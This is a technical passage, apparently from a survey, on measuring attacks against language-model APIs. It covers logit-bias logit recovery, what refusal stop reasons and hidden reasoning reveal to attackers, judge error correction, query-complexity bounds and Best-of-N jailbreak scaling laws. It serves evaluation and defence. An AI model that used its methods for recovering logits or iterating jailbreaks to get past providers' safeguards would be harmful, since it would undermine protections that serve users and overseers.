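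Carlini's team told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noticed that since 3 March the bias had still affected which tokens the model wrote but no longer changed the returned logprobs. Callers could therefore no longer use the bias to choose which tokens appeared in the logprobs list. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to about 4 March 2024 and noted that the endpoint now returned 20 logprobs instead of five.

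OpenAI had closed a similar gap in 2023. Before then, according to Carlini and colleagues, callers could get logprobs for the tokens in their own prompts. An attacker could presumably have added the desired opening to the prompt and read its probability in one call, even if that opening was very unlikely.

If an API hides the effect of logit bias on logprobs, callers can still recover the logits, but they need more queries. When the model always writes its most likely token, a caller can find the bias at which a hidden token replaces it, and that bias equals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this attack by Carlini and colleagues took 3.7 calls per logit, compared with 0.25 when the endpoint returned five logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs if a provider removes logit bias altogether, though removing it would deprive honest developers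 of a useful tool. OpenAI still listed the setting in October 2026, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter.

The two teams disagreed about whether to treat the leak as a problem. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might want to keep it because customers can use full logits to check what they are getting. If the logits change but still fit the same $d$-dimensional space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the final layer has changed, as it would after full retraining. A customer could also find out whether a company is secretly selling access to someone else's open model. OpenAI's fix made both the attacks and these checks much more expensive.

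### Replies that stop early or come from another model

With text-only access, the attacker has almost nothing but the reply, which may be incomplete. OpenAI reports whether each reply ended naturally, reached the length limit or was stopped by a content filter. The length limit counts hidden reasoning as well as visible text. The experiments with PAIR and TAP stopped replies after 150 tokens, and a reasoning model could reach that limit before it begins its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for the model of that name.

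Anthropic's recent models have classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the caller then gets a normal response instead of an error, with "refusal" as the stop reason and a category that names the policy area. In an example from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the reply is empty and the category is "cyber". The model's own refusals have the same stop reason, but Anthropic says the category identifies the classifier that blocked a request. The category helps developers fix false alarms, but it also gives an attacker more than the single bit of decision-only access.

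Interruptions can make a judge miss a success or count a failure as one.

| What happened | How the judge can miss a success | How the judge can count a failure as a success |
|---|---|---|
| The length limit cut off the reply | The harmful detail would have come later | The cut removed a refusal that followed an agreeable opening |
| A classifier stopped the reply partway | The text already sent answered the request, but the tester recorded a block | The reply contains an agreeable opening and nothing useful |
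| A classifier blocked the request before any text | There is no answer to miss | The judge looks only for refusal phrases and finds none in an empty reply |
| Another model answered | The first model wrote part of a harmful answer, but the tester kept only the second model's reply | The tester attributes the second model's answer to the first |

A tester can prevent some of these errors by saving the stop reason and model name with every reply. How to attribute a harmful reply depends on what the tester is evaluating. If a developer has set up an automatic fallback, a harmful answer from the second model is a failure of the developer's service, but it is not evidence about the model that declined.

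The effect of a length limit depends on the judge. Suppose a tester collects 100 replies. Eighty are plain refusals. Another ten start agreeably but turn into refusals after 60 tokens. The last ten comply; five reach the harmful detail by token 120 and the other five by token 400. A lenient judge counts every reply that sounds agreeable and contains no refusal, while a strict judge counts only replies with harmful detail.

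| Length limit | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 20% | 0% |
| 150 tokens | 10% | 5% |
| 500 tokens | 10% | 10% |

The same replies thus give a success rate between 0% and 20%. Two papers that used different length limits can therefore report different results for the same attack, even if they tested the same prompts on the same model. The agreeable refusals in this example are realistic, since Llama 2 sometimes began with "Sure" and refused in the same sentence.

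### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the measured success rate. Let $t$ be the true success rate per reply, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it counts) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of failures it counts as successes). The measured rate is

$$m = s\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

Suppose the true rate is 10%, the sensitivity 80% and the false positive rate 5%. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are real successes, and the judge counts 80 of them. It also counts 45 of the 900 failures. The measured rate is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, and 45 of the 125 counted successes (36%) are false. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

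$$t = \frac{m - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The measured rate looks close to the true one here only because the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel. Real judges can be much further off. In Chao and colleagues' check for PAIR, Llama Guard counted 53% of real jailbreaks and 7% of failures as successes, while GPT-4 counted 93% and 16%. On a target with a true success rate of 10%, Llama Guard would report 11.6% and GPT-4 23.7%, and more than half of the successes counted by either judge would be false. A researcher who switched judges between two experiments could mistake the difference in rates for an improvement in the attack.

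False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. At a true success rate of 1%, the judge from the first example would give a measured rate of 5.75%, and 86% of the successes it counted would be false. The correction also depends on accurate estimates of $s$ and $f$. If people check 100 failed replies and find that the judge counted five as successes, its real false positive rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. With a measured rate of 12.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true success rate could then be between about 2% and 14%.

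A judge's error rates on complete replies don't apply to shortened ones. Suppose a stricter length limit lowers the judge's sensitivity to 50% and raises its false positive rate to 10%. The measured success rate rises from 12.5% to 14%, although the target hasn't changed, and 64% of the counted successes are now false. A tester using the old error rates would wrongly correct the 14% to 12%. To avoid this, the people who check the judge should grade full replies, while the judge sees the same replies cut to the experiment's length limit.

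The formula is for single replies and can't be applied directly to ASR@B, because the judge's false alarms add up over repeated calls. Having people read the accepted replies is safer. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score the first accepted reply for how specific and convincing it was, so a reply that is only an agreeable opening should score low.

### Reasoning the caller cannot read

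Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full chain of thought, but Anthropic's newer models return at most a summary. With the full text, an attacker could learn much more from a refusal. Suppose the target refuses two prompts in the same words, but its reasoning shows that it recognised the first request as harmful immediately, whereas it nearly accepted the stated purpose of the second and refused because of one detail. The attacker would continue with the second prompt and change that detail. The reasoning can also contain harmful information even if the final answer is a refusal, and hiding the reasoning keeps that information from the attacker.

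Hidden reasoning would also make logprobs less useful if an endpoint returned them for the visible reply. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is an average over every chain of thought $r$ the model might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

The endpoint can return only $p(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain of thought $r$ that it sampled. Suppose 1% of the model's chains of thought lead it to comply, and an agreeable first word has a probability of 98% after those chains and almost zero after the rest. The attacker would see a value near zero in 99 calls out of 100, and still in 98 if a better prompt doubled the share of compliant chains to 2%. To detect the improvement, the attacker would have to count successes over many calls, as with text-only access.

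OpenAI still reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so a caller can see when one prompt made the model think for longer than another. This is a poor guide to how close the model came to complying, since a harder question can also make it think for longer. A summary of the reasoning can be more useful. Anthropic's guidance on what its classifiers block includes requests that try to extract the summarised thinking.

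Honest users lose the same information. A pharmacist whose question is refused can't see whether the model misread a drug name or classified the question as dangerous. A developer can't trace a wrong answer to the step where it went wrong. Hidden reasoning also makes bills hard to check. Anthropic said in its October 2025 documentation that it charges for the full thinking tokens, not the summary, so a customer could be billed for 3,000 tokens, see only 400, and be unable to verify the count.

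The reasoning could show an outside auditor whether a model refused because it understood the danger or because of a superficial feature, such as a suspicious word. Without it, the auditor has to change one detail of the prompt at a time and see whether the model still refuses. This is much the same work as an attacker's search, and it also takes many calls.

Anthropic also restricts how people can use the hidden text they receive. The endpoint returns the thinking in encrypted blocks, which a developer sends back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. On several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic accepts a block only from the account that created it or a linked one. The company says this protects private information in leaked transcripts. It also says the restriction makes it harder for banned users to move their transcripts to new accounts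 if they were collecting Claude's output to train other models. If an unlinked account sends a block, the endpoint drops the thinking and continues without an error. An auditor who replays a customer's transcript from an unlinked account is therefore testing the model without its earlier reasoning, and may fail to reproduce the behaviour the customer reported.

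## How much each reply tells an attacker

An attacker learns less from each reply when an endpoint shortens its list of probabilities or hides the model's reasoning. Information theory measures what a reply reveals in bits, and fewer bits per reply should mean more queries per attack. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) turns this idea into a formula for the minimum number of queries. The formula does not give a true minimum, but the number of queries an attacker needs can still be inversely proportional to the information in each reply.

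### Mutual information

The entropy of an unknown $T$ measures how uncertain someone is about it:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 1,024 equally likely options has 10 bits, because 1,024 is $2^{10}$. The mutual information between a reply $Z$ and the unknown $T$ is the average amount by which seeing the reply reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

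Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a provider runs a classifier on the model's replies, and considers yes and no equally likely. A reply that settles the question gives the attacker 1 bit of information. If the reply points to the wrong answer 40% of the time, the attacker is 60% sure after reading it. The remaining uncertainty is $h(0.4) = 0.971$ bits, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$. The reply therefore gives about $1 - 0.971 = 0.029$ bits.

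By the same arithmetic, finding one of 1,024 options takes at least 10 correct yes-or-no answers, because each carries at most 1 bit. Ten are enough if each question halves the list. If 40% of the answers are wrong, each carries at most 0.029 bits, so collecting the 10 bits needed takes at least 345 answers. Accepting a 1% chance of picking the wrong option lowers this minimum only to about 338.

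The limit still applies when each question is chosen based on earlier answers. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains that the total information is still at most the sum of what the single answers can carry. A simple strategy can need far more answers than the bound. Someone who repeated each of the ten halving questions and took the majority answer would need about 230 repetitions per question, or 2,300 answers in total, to be 99% sure of the result.

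### The claimed minimum

Kaneko and Baldwin describe an attack as an attempt to infer a target property $T$, which could be the text of a hidden system prompt or whether a jailbreak succeeds. They claim that an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries, where $I_{\max}$ is the most information about $T$ that any single query can return. With 0.1 bits per query and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 67 queries.

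A simple case shows that this formula can't give a minimum number of queries. If $T$ is a yes-or-no property and one reply reveals it without error, that reply carries 1 bit and the attacker needs only one query. But the formula gives $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ queries at an error rate of 1% and about 10 at 0.1%, and the number keeps growing as the permitted error shrinks.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start correctly from the fact that the replies must remove all the attacker's initial uncertainty except what remains at the end:

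$$N I_{\max} \ge H(T) - (\text{remaining uncertainty})$$

Kaneko and Baldwin then note that the remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and conclude that $N I_{\max}$ is at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. But the remaining uncertainty is subtracted from $H(T)$, so an upper limit on it shows only that $N I_{\max}$ is greater than $H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no property and a 1% error rate, that bound is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, which is uninformative because $N I_{\max}$ cannot be negative. They kept the same proof in the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

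### What Fano's inequality supports

Fano's inequality, the result that the proof tries to use, limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone's guess about $T$ is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. To remove that uncertainty, one could first ask whether the guess is right, which is worth $h(\varepsilon)$ bits. In the share $\varepsilon$ of cases where it is wrong, one would also have to find out which of the other $K-1$ options is correct. For $K$ equally likely options, this gives

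$$N \ge \frac{\log_2 K - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2(K-1)}{I_{\max}}$$

With two options, the numerator is $1 - h(\varepsilon)$, which is 0.92 at an error rate of 1% and never exceeds 1. The bound therefore correctly allows one query when a reply reveals the property exactly.

For long hidden texts, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a valid but very weak minimum for the information an attacker needs. If a system prompt could be any of $2^{1000}$ equally likely texts, Fano's inequality shows that an attacker needs at least about 990 bits to identify it with a 1% error rate, while their formula gives a minimum of only 6.6. They derive a bound close to Fano's for this case, then replace it with the weaker formula.

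The disputed formula does give a sufficient number of queries. In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) studied how many independent samples it takes to tell which of two known distributions produced them. They proved that $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ divided by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions are, is always enough. When the two possibilities are equally likely, this divergence equals the mutual information, so the bound is exactly Kaneko and Baldwin's expression.

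The table compares the two numbers for an attacker who gets independent answers about a balanced yes-or-no property, follows the majority and accepts a 1% error rate.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Answers needed | Kaneko and Baldwin's "minimum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 32 | about 130 | 229 |
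| 45% | 0.0072 | 128 | about 540 | 920 |

In every row, the attacker succeeds with fewer replies than the claimed minimum. But between the last two rows, the information per reply falls to a quarter and the number of replies needed roughly quadruples. At a fixed error rate, Fano's minimum and Richter's sufficient number are both a constant divided by the information per reply, and for weak signals the true number lies between them. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) also supports this inverse relationship, with a formula that gives the smallest possible number up to constant factors and can be written using divergences of the same family. The relationship breaks down for strong signals because an attacker must send at least one query.

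The number of replies an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information in each reply only if the attacker weighs replies by how much they reveal. Suppose one reply in 100 reveals the property and the other 99 reveal nothing. An attacker who waits for the revealing reply needs 390 replies for a 1% error rate, compared with about 54,000 for one who turns every reply into a yes-or-no vote, guessing when it reveals nothing. Richter and colleagues show that for such majority votes, the number of replies that suffices grows with the square of the inverse divergence, so halving the information can quadruple that number. Their better method requires knowing how likely each reply is under both possibilities, which an attacker at an endpoint usually has to estimate.

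### The disclosure experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured how many queries attacks took when the attacker could see more or less of the model's output. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract a system prompt, to jailbreak the model, or to recover an article that the researchers had trained the model to forget. The attacker saw the text alone, the text with logits, the text with the model's reasoning, or all three.

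Two of the three attack methods were adaptive, meaning they used earlier replies to choose the next prompt. PAIR gave the extra output to its attacker model as feedback. A version of GCG replaced suffix tokens one at a time to make words of acceptance more likely than words of refusal. When logits weren't available, it estimated these likelihoods by sampling replies. The third method only paraphrased the original request, without using the replies. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

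An attack needed about a thousand queries when replies contained only text, about a hundred when they included logits, and a few dozen when they showed the reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per reply on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the queries. The average slopes for the adaptive attacks were between −0.97 and −1.03 for all seven models. For paraphrasing they were between −0.32 and 0.26, as expected of a method that doesn't use the extra output.

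These slopes are evidence for the inverse relationship but not for the disputed formula, because changing the numerator from $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ to $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ moves the whole line down without changing its slope. Kaneko and Baldwin also point out that no adaptive attack used fewer queries than their formula allows. But GCG and PAIR probably use the information in replies inefficiently, so they could stay above the line even if the line is too high.

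The reported savings may not come from disclosure alone. The text-only version of GCG had to use queries for sampling, so some of its extra queries are due to that method, not to text-only attacks in general. The researchers got reasoning from GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 by asking them to think step by step, which can change the answer as well as what the attacker sees. The 2,000-query limit also makes the figure of a thousand hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many queries the unfinished attacks would have taken.

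When the researchers made the replies less random, by reducing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 or sampling only from a smaller set of likely tokens, the estimated information fell and the attacks took longer. A provider can use this as a defence only if it controls the settings. If callers can choose the temperature, as Chao and colleagues did in their tests of PAIR, an attacker can raise it.

### How the researchers measured information and success

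Nobody can measure the mutual information between a reply and an attack's success directly from an endpoint, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it with RoBERTa, an older language model, to which they added a few trainable layers. They trained these layers to recognise which signals went with which success labels. They did this with three standard methods, each of which estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, and kept the highest result. In theory, each method gives a value no higher than the true one. But estimates from limited data can err in either direction, and choosing the highest makes an overestimate more likely.

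*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a reliable lower bound on mutual information can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples, so a few thousand examples can certify only around ten bits. This limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no success label, which carries at most 1 bit, but it would matter for a hidden system prompt, which can contain hundreds. The experiment avoided the problem by using the success label for all three kinds of attack. As a result, it did not measure information about the hidden text itself, which is the quantity in the formula for hidden texts.

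The size of the estimates is also puzzling. Kaneko and Baldwin report that revealing logits or reasoning added about 0.5 bits per query. A signal can't carry more information about a label than the label's entropy, and a yes-or-no label has at least 0.5 bits of entropy only if successes make up between 11% and 89% of cases. If 11% of single queries succeeded, an attacker would need about nine tries on average, not a few dozen. The data used for the estimates may have contained a larger share of successes than the attacks themselves. The horizontal position of the points on the plot would then depend partly on how the researchers assembled the data.

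For jailbreaks, an attack counted as successful when OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged the reply in any harmful category. An earlier version of this classifier missed most jailbroken replies in Yu and colleagues' tests. Missed successes make the query counts too high because the attack continues, while false alarms end it early and make them too low. For the other two kinds of attack, the recovered text had to score at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text appears in the same order in another. This test is more objective, but it still accepts copies with mistakes.

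### Learning a fact and finding a prompt

A system prompt exists before the attacker sends anything, and each reply can reveal part of it. Jailbreaking is different because the main difficulty is finding a prompt that works. The attacker can usually tell whether a particular prompt works by sending it and reading the reply. Mutual information about that one prompt's success doesn't measure how hard it is to find a working prompt.

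Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate prompts works and every failure returns the same refusal. The endpoint responds only to the prompt it receives, so the attacker has to try the candidates one by one, which takes 512.5 target calls on average. If the attacker could instead ask whether the working prompt was in a given half of the remaining candidates, ten yes-or-no answers would identify it. The first reply gives the attacker about 0.011 bits of information on average, because it is almost certain to be a refusal.

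If none of the attacker's candidate prompts works, the attacker will fail even after learning the whole system prompt and reading all the model's reasoning. If half of them work, an attacker who learns nothing from the replies will succeed after two tries on average. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, suggests that a provider can calculate a limit on an attacker's progress per hour by multiplying the bits revealed per query by the number of queries it allows in that time. This is a reasonable limit on how fast someone can extract a secret from the replies, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one query.

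*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to find a working input, though for classifiers and not for language models. The bound is higher when the classifier's errors vary more with its training data and with chance during training, because an attacker who doesn't know that data is then less able to predict the errors. Attackers of language models often start with a better idea of where the errors are, because they can study a surrogate model first.

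Fano's inequality can also apply to a search, but only if finding a solution would reveal a hidden fact. In an example from Scarlett and Cevher, someone uses noisy measurements to look for the lowest point of an unknown curve. The curve is one of two, chosen so that no point is nearly lowest on both. Anyone who finds a good point has therefore also identified the curve, which takes a certain amount of information. Proving a similar bound for jailbreaks would require a set of possible target models such that any prompt works on at most a few of them. A suffix that transfers between models breaks this condition, because an attacker can use it successfully without learning which model is behind the endpoint.

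## How success grows with the number of queries

An attacker who learns nothing from a refusal can still try again. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is 1%, the attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts, a 90% chance after 230 and a 99% chance after 459.

This formula describes a single request, but ASR@B is an average over many requests, some much harder than others. This variation in difficulty changes the shape of the curve so much that the average success rate per attempt poorly predicts how often an attacker who makes many attempts will succeed.

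### Easy and hard requests

Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is again 1% per attempt, but after 230 attempts the attacker has succeeded on just under 50% of the requests instead of 90%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, repeated attempts succeed on fewer of them than the formula predicts from the average success rate.

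In practice difficulty varies more smoothly, and researchers often describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for unknown probabilities. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are its two parameters. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success chance close to zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the mean is again 1%, but only about 18% of requests have a chance above 1%, and half have a chance below 1 in 16,000. For a request drawn at random from this distribution, the chance of at least one success in 230 attempts is only about 28%. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 9,700 attempts, and raising it to 90% takes about 94 billion.

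The slow growth follows from the shape of the distribution near zero. If $\theta$ is the success chance of a request and $f(\theta)$ its density, the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^N f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

When $N$ is large, only requests with a very small $\theta$ contribute. For these, $(1-\theta)^N$ is close to $e^{-N\theta}$, and the Beta density is close to a constant times $\theta^{\alpha-1}$. The constant is $\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)/(\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta))$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Substituting $u = N\theta$ gives

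$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha} \int_0^\infty u^{\alpha-1} e^{-u}\, du = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

because the last integral equals $\Gamma(\alpha)$. This is a power law. The requests left after $N$ attempts are mostly those with a success chance below about $1/N$, and their share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. In the example, the share is about $1.25 \times N^{-0.1}$, so doubling the number of attempts removes only 7% of the remaining failures. If every request had a 1% chance, 69 more attempts would always remove half of them.

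Repeated attempts can succeed on far fewer requests than the average success rate of a single attempt suggests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 attempts per request to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, behind each of two defences. SAGE, which has the model assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. If all requests were equally hard, 100 attempts would succeed on about 18% of requests behind SAGE and 99% behind the classifier. The measured figures were 12% and 10%. The prompt for each request stayed the same, so the classifier gave nearly the same verdict every time, and most requests either always passed or never did. SAGE's verdict is part of the model's sampled output, so each attempt produced a new one. The difference between 12% and 10% is too small to rank the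 defences, since two other runs of much the same SAGE test gave 15% and 8%.

### Best-of-N sampling

The best-known measurements of repeated attempts are in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until a reply is harmful or the query budget runs out. It doesn't use the replies to choose the next prompt. The paper tests the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

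With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 50% and 41%, respectively. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. The first 100 attempts therefore produced more than half of the successes, which would be expected if some requests succeed quickly and others need many more attempts. The researchers ran each search once and estimated the results for smaller budgets, including the 100-attempt figures, by resampling the outcomes.

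Both the repetition and the random changes mattered. On three models, sending 500 altered versions of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the original 500 times. But successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when sent again, so success usually came from both a more effective wording and luck.

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = a N^{-b}$$

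When ASR is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost the same as the share of failures, so the formula from Hughes and colleagues is nearly the power law derived above, but the two differ at lower success rates. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 1,000 attempts, and the exponent is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, their formula gives a success rate of 77%, while a power law in the share of failures gives 80%.

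They also tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and GPT-4o's measured success rate rose slightly faster than a power law would predict.

The exponent and constant describe one attack on one set of requests. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another published attack, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274, a drop that extrapolating the original curve would not have predicted.

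### Predicting large budgets from small samples

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is expensive for someone who only wants to assess a model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed SABER, which estimates the result from about 100 attempts per request.

Putting each request's measured success rate into the formula for independent attempts fails for hard requests, because a small sample often contains no successes. A request with a true success chance of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% probability of producing no success in 100 attempts. The tester would then record its rate as zero and predict that it never succeeds, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

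SABER instead fits a Beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together. It chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely, and treats a request with no successes as one whose chance is probably low but not necessarily zero. The most accurate version then starts from the measured success rate after $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend the curve:

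$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the remaining 40% shrinks by a factor of $0.1^{0.4} \approx 0.40$ over 1,000 attempts. The prediction is therefore 84%. A larger $\alpha$ means that success grows faster with the budget. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but that contradicts their own formula.)

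SABER was tested with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges on 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In six of the 12 combinations, the true figure was above 97%, which makes large errors less likely. In the other six, SABER's average error was about 2.5 points, and its worst prediction was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

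The choice of judge could change the success rate by more than SABER's prediction error. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, and SABER's predictions were within about a point of each. Because SABER predicts the success rate under a particular judge, its forecast will include any harmless replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

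SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the text changes would reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. In the other two examples, it predicted 382 attempts when the actual number was 320, and 197 when the actual number was 223. These are short extrapolations. An estimate for 100,000 attempts would depend much more on whether the Beta distribution accurately describes very hard requests, and 200 attempts provide the least information about those.

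### Power laws and exponentials

With a Beta distribution, some requests are always arbitrarily close to impossible. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens if a strong attack gives even the hardest request a fixed minimum chance of success. Their formula for the share of requests that survive $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \text{ASR@}k \approx C\, k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}$$

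The highest probability of a safe reply for any request is $e^{-\mu}$. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, this probability is 1, so $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has at least a 10% chance of success, the highest safe probability is 0.9 and $\mu$ is about 0.105. The exponential term then halves the remaining failures about every seven attempts. A larger exponent $\nu$ means that requests near the safest end are rarer.

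The formula requires only that the share of requests within a small distance of the safest end grows as a power of that distance. Halder and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, which the formula doesn't depend on. They derive the two kinds of growth from a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, in which an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the language model's output towards unsafe replies. A weak field gives power-law growth and a strong field gives exponential growth.

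In experiments by Halder and colleagues, a universal suffix from GCG lowered the highest safe probability on Llama 3.2 3B to about 0.9, and the failures fell much faster than a power law. On a stronger GPT model, the same kind of attack gave roughly a power law. They conclude that the type of growth depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They did not test models with additional defences. They also used universal suffixes, so an attack fitted to each model could move the boundary between the two kinds of growth.

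The exponential term is easy to miss when extrapolating from a small budget. Suppose again that an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, with an exponent of 0.4. A pure power law predicts that the attack will still fail on 16% of requests after 1,000 attempts and 6% after 10,000. Adding an exponential term with $\mu = 0.001$ reduces these shares to 6.5% and practically zero. During the first 100 attempts, the extra term lowers the share of failures by less than a tenth, which a test with a few hundred requests could easily miss.

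A curve can also look exponential simply because the test set is finite. Once the attack has succeeded on every request but the hardest, the expected share of failures shrinks exponentially at a rate set by that request's chance of success per attempt. Suppose these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Across an unlimited supply of requests, about 0.1% will still have failed after 1,000 attempts each, and the curve follows a power law. In a test set of 100 requests with chances of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, the expected share is only 0.00004%, because no request has a chance below 1%.

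Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the reported change from a power law to an exponential could be such an effect. He also disputes the power law itself. In his model, each request has a difficulty $E$ and a success chance of about $e^{-E}$ per attempt, and $E$ follows a bell curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 1.89. The success chance per attempt is about 6% for a request of average difficulty, 1% at one standard deviation above the mean and 0.15% at two. Extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. A forecast that keeps the exponent fixed would then be too low at large budgets, as some forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were.

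Biroli used his model to predict results for up to 10,000 attempts from results for up to 100, a longer range than SABER's. But he tested it only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly by adding noise to the model's internal vectors for the prompt, which nobody can do through an endpoint. A smaller test with random changes to characters gave similar results.

The four descriptions differ mainly in what they assume about requests that the sample has hardly measured.

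| Assumption about the hardest requests | Share that survives $N$ attempts |
|---|---|
| All requests have the same success chance $p$ | $(1-p)^N$ |
| Success chances follow a Beta distribution | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| Every request has some minimum success chance | Falls as $N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$ |
| Difficulty follows a bell curve | Falls as a power of $N$ whose exponent slowly rises |

### Where extrapolation fails

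All four assume that every request succeeds eventually, and a small sample often can't test this. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and fails on the other 40 after 100 attempts each. If those 40 can never succeed, ASR will stay at 60%. If each attempt on them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, all 4,000 attempts would still fail 67% of the time, so the sample can't rule out this slow growth. In that case, 10,000 attempts per request would raise ASR to about 85%.

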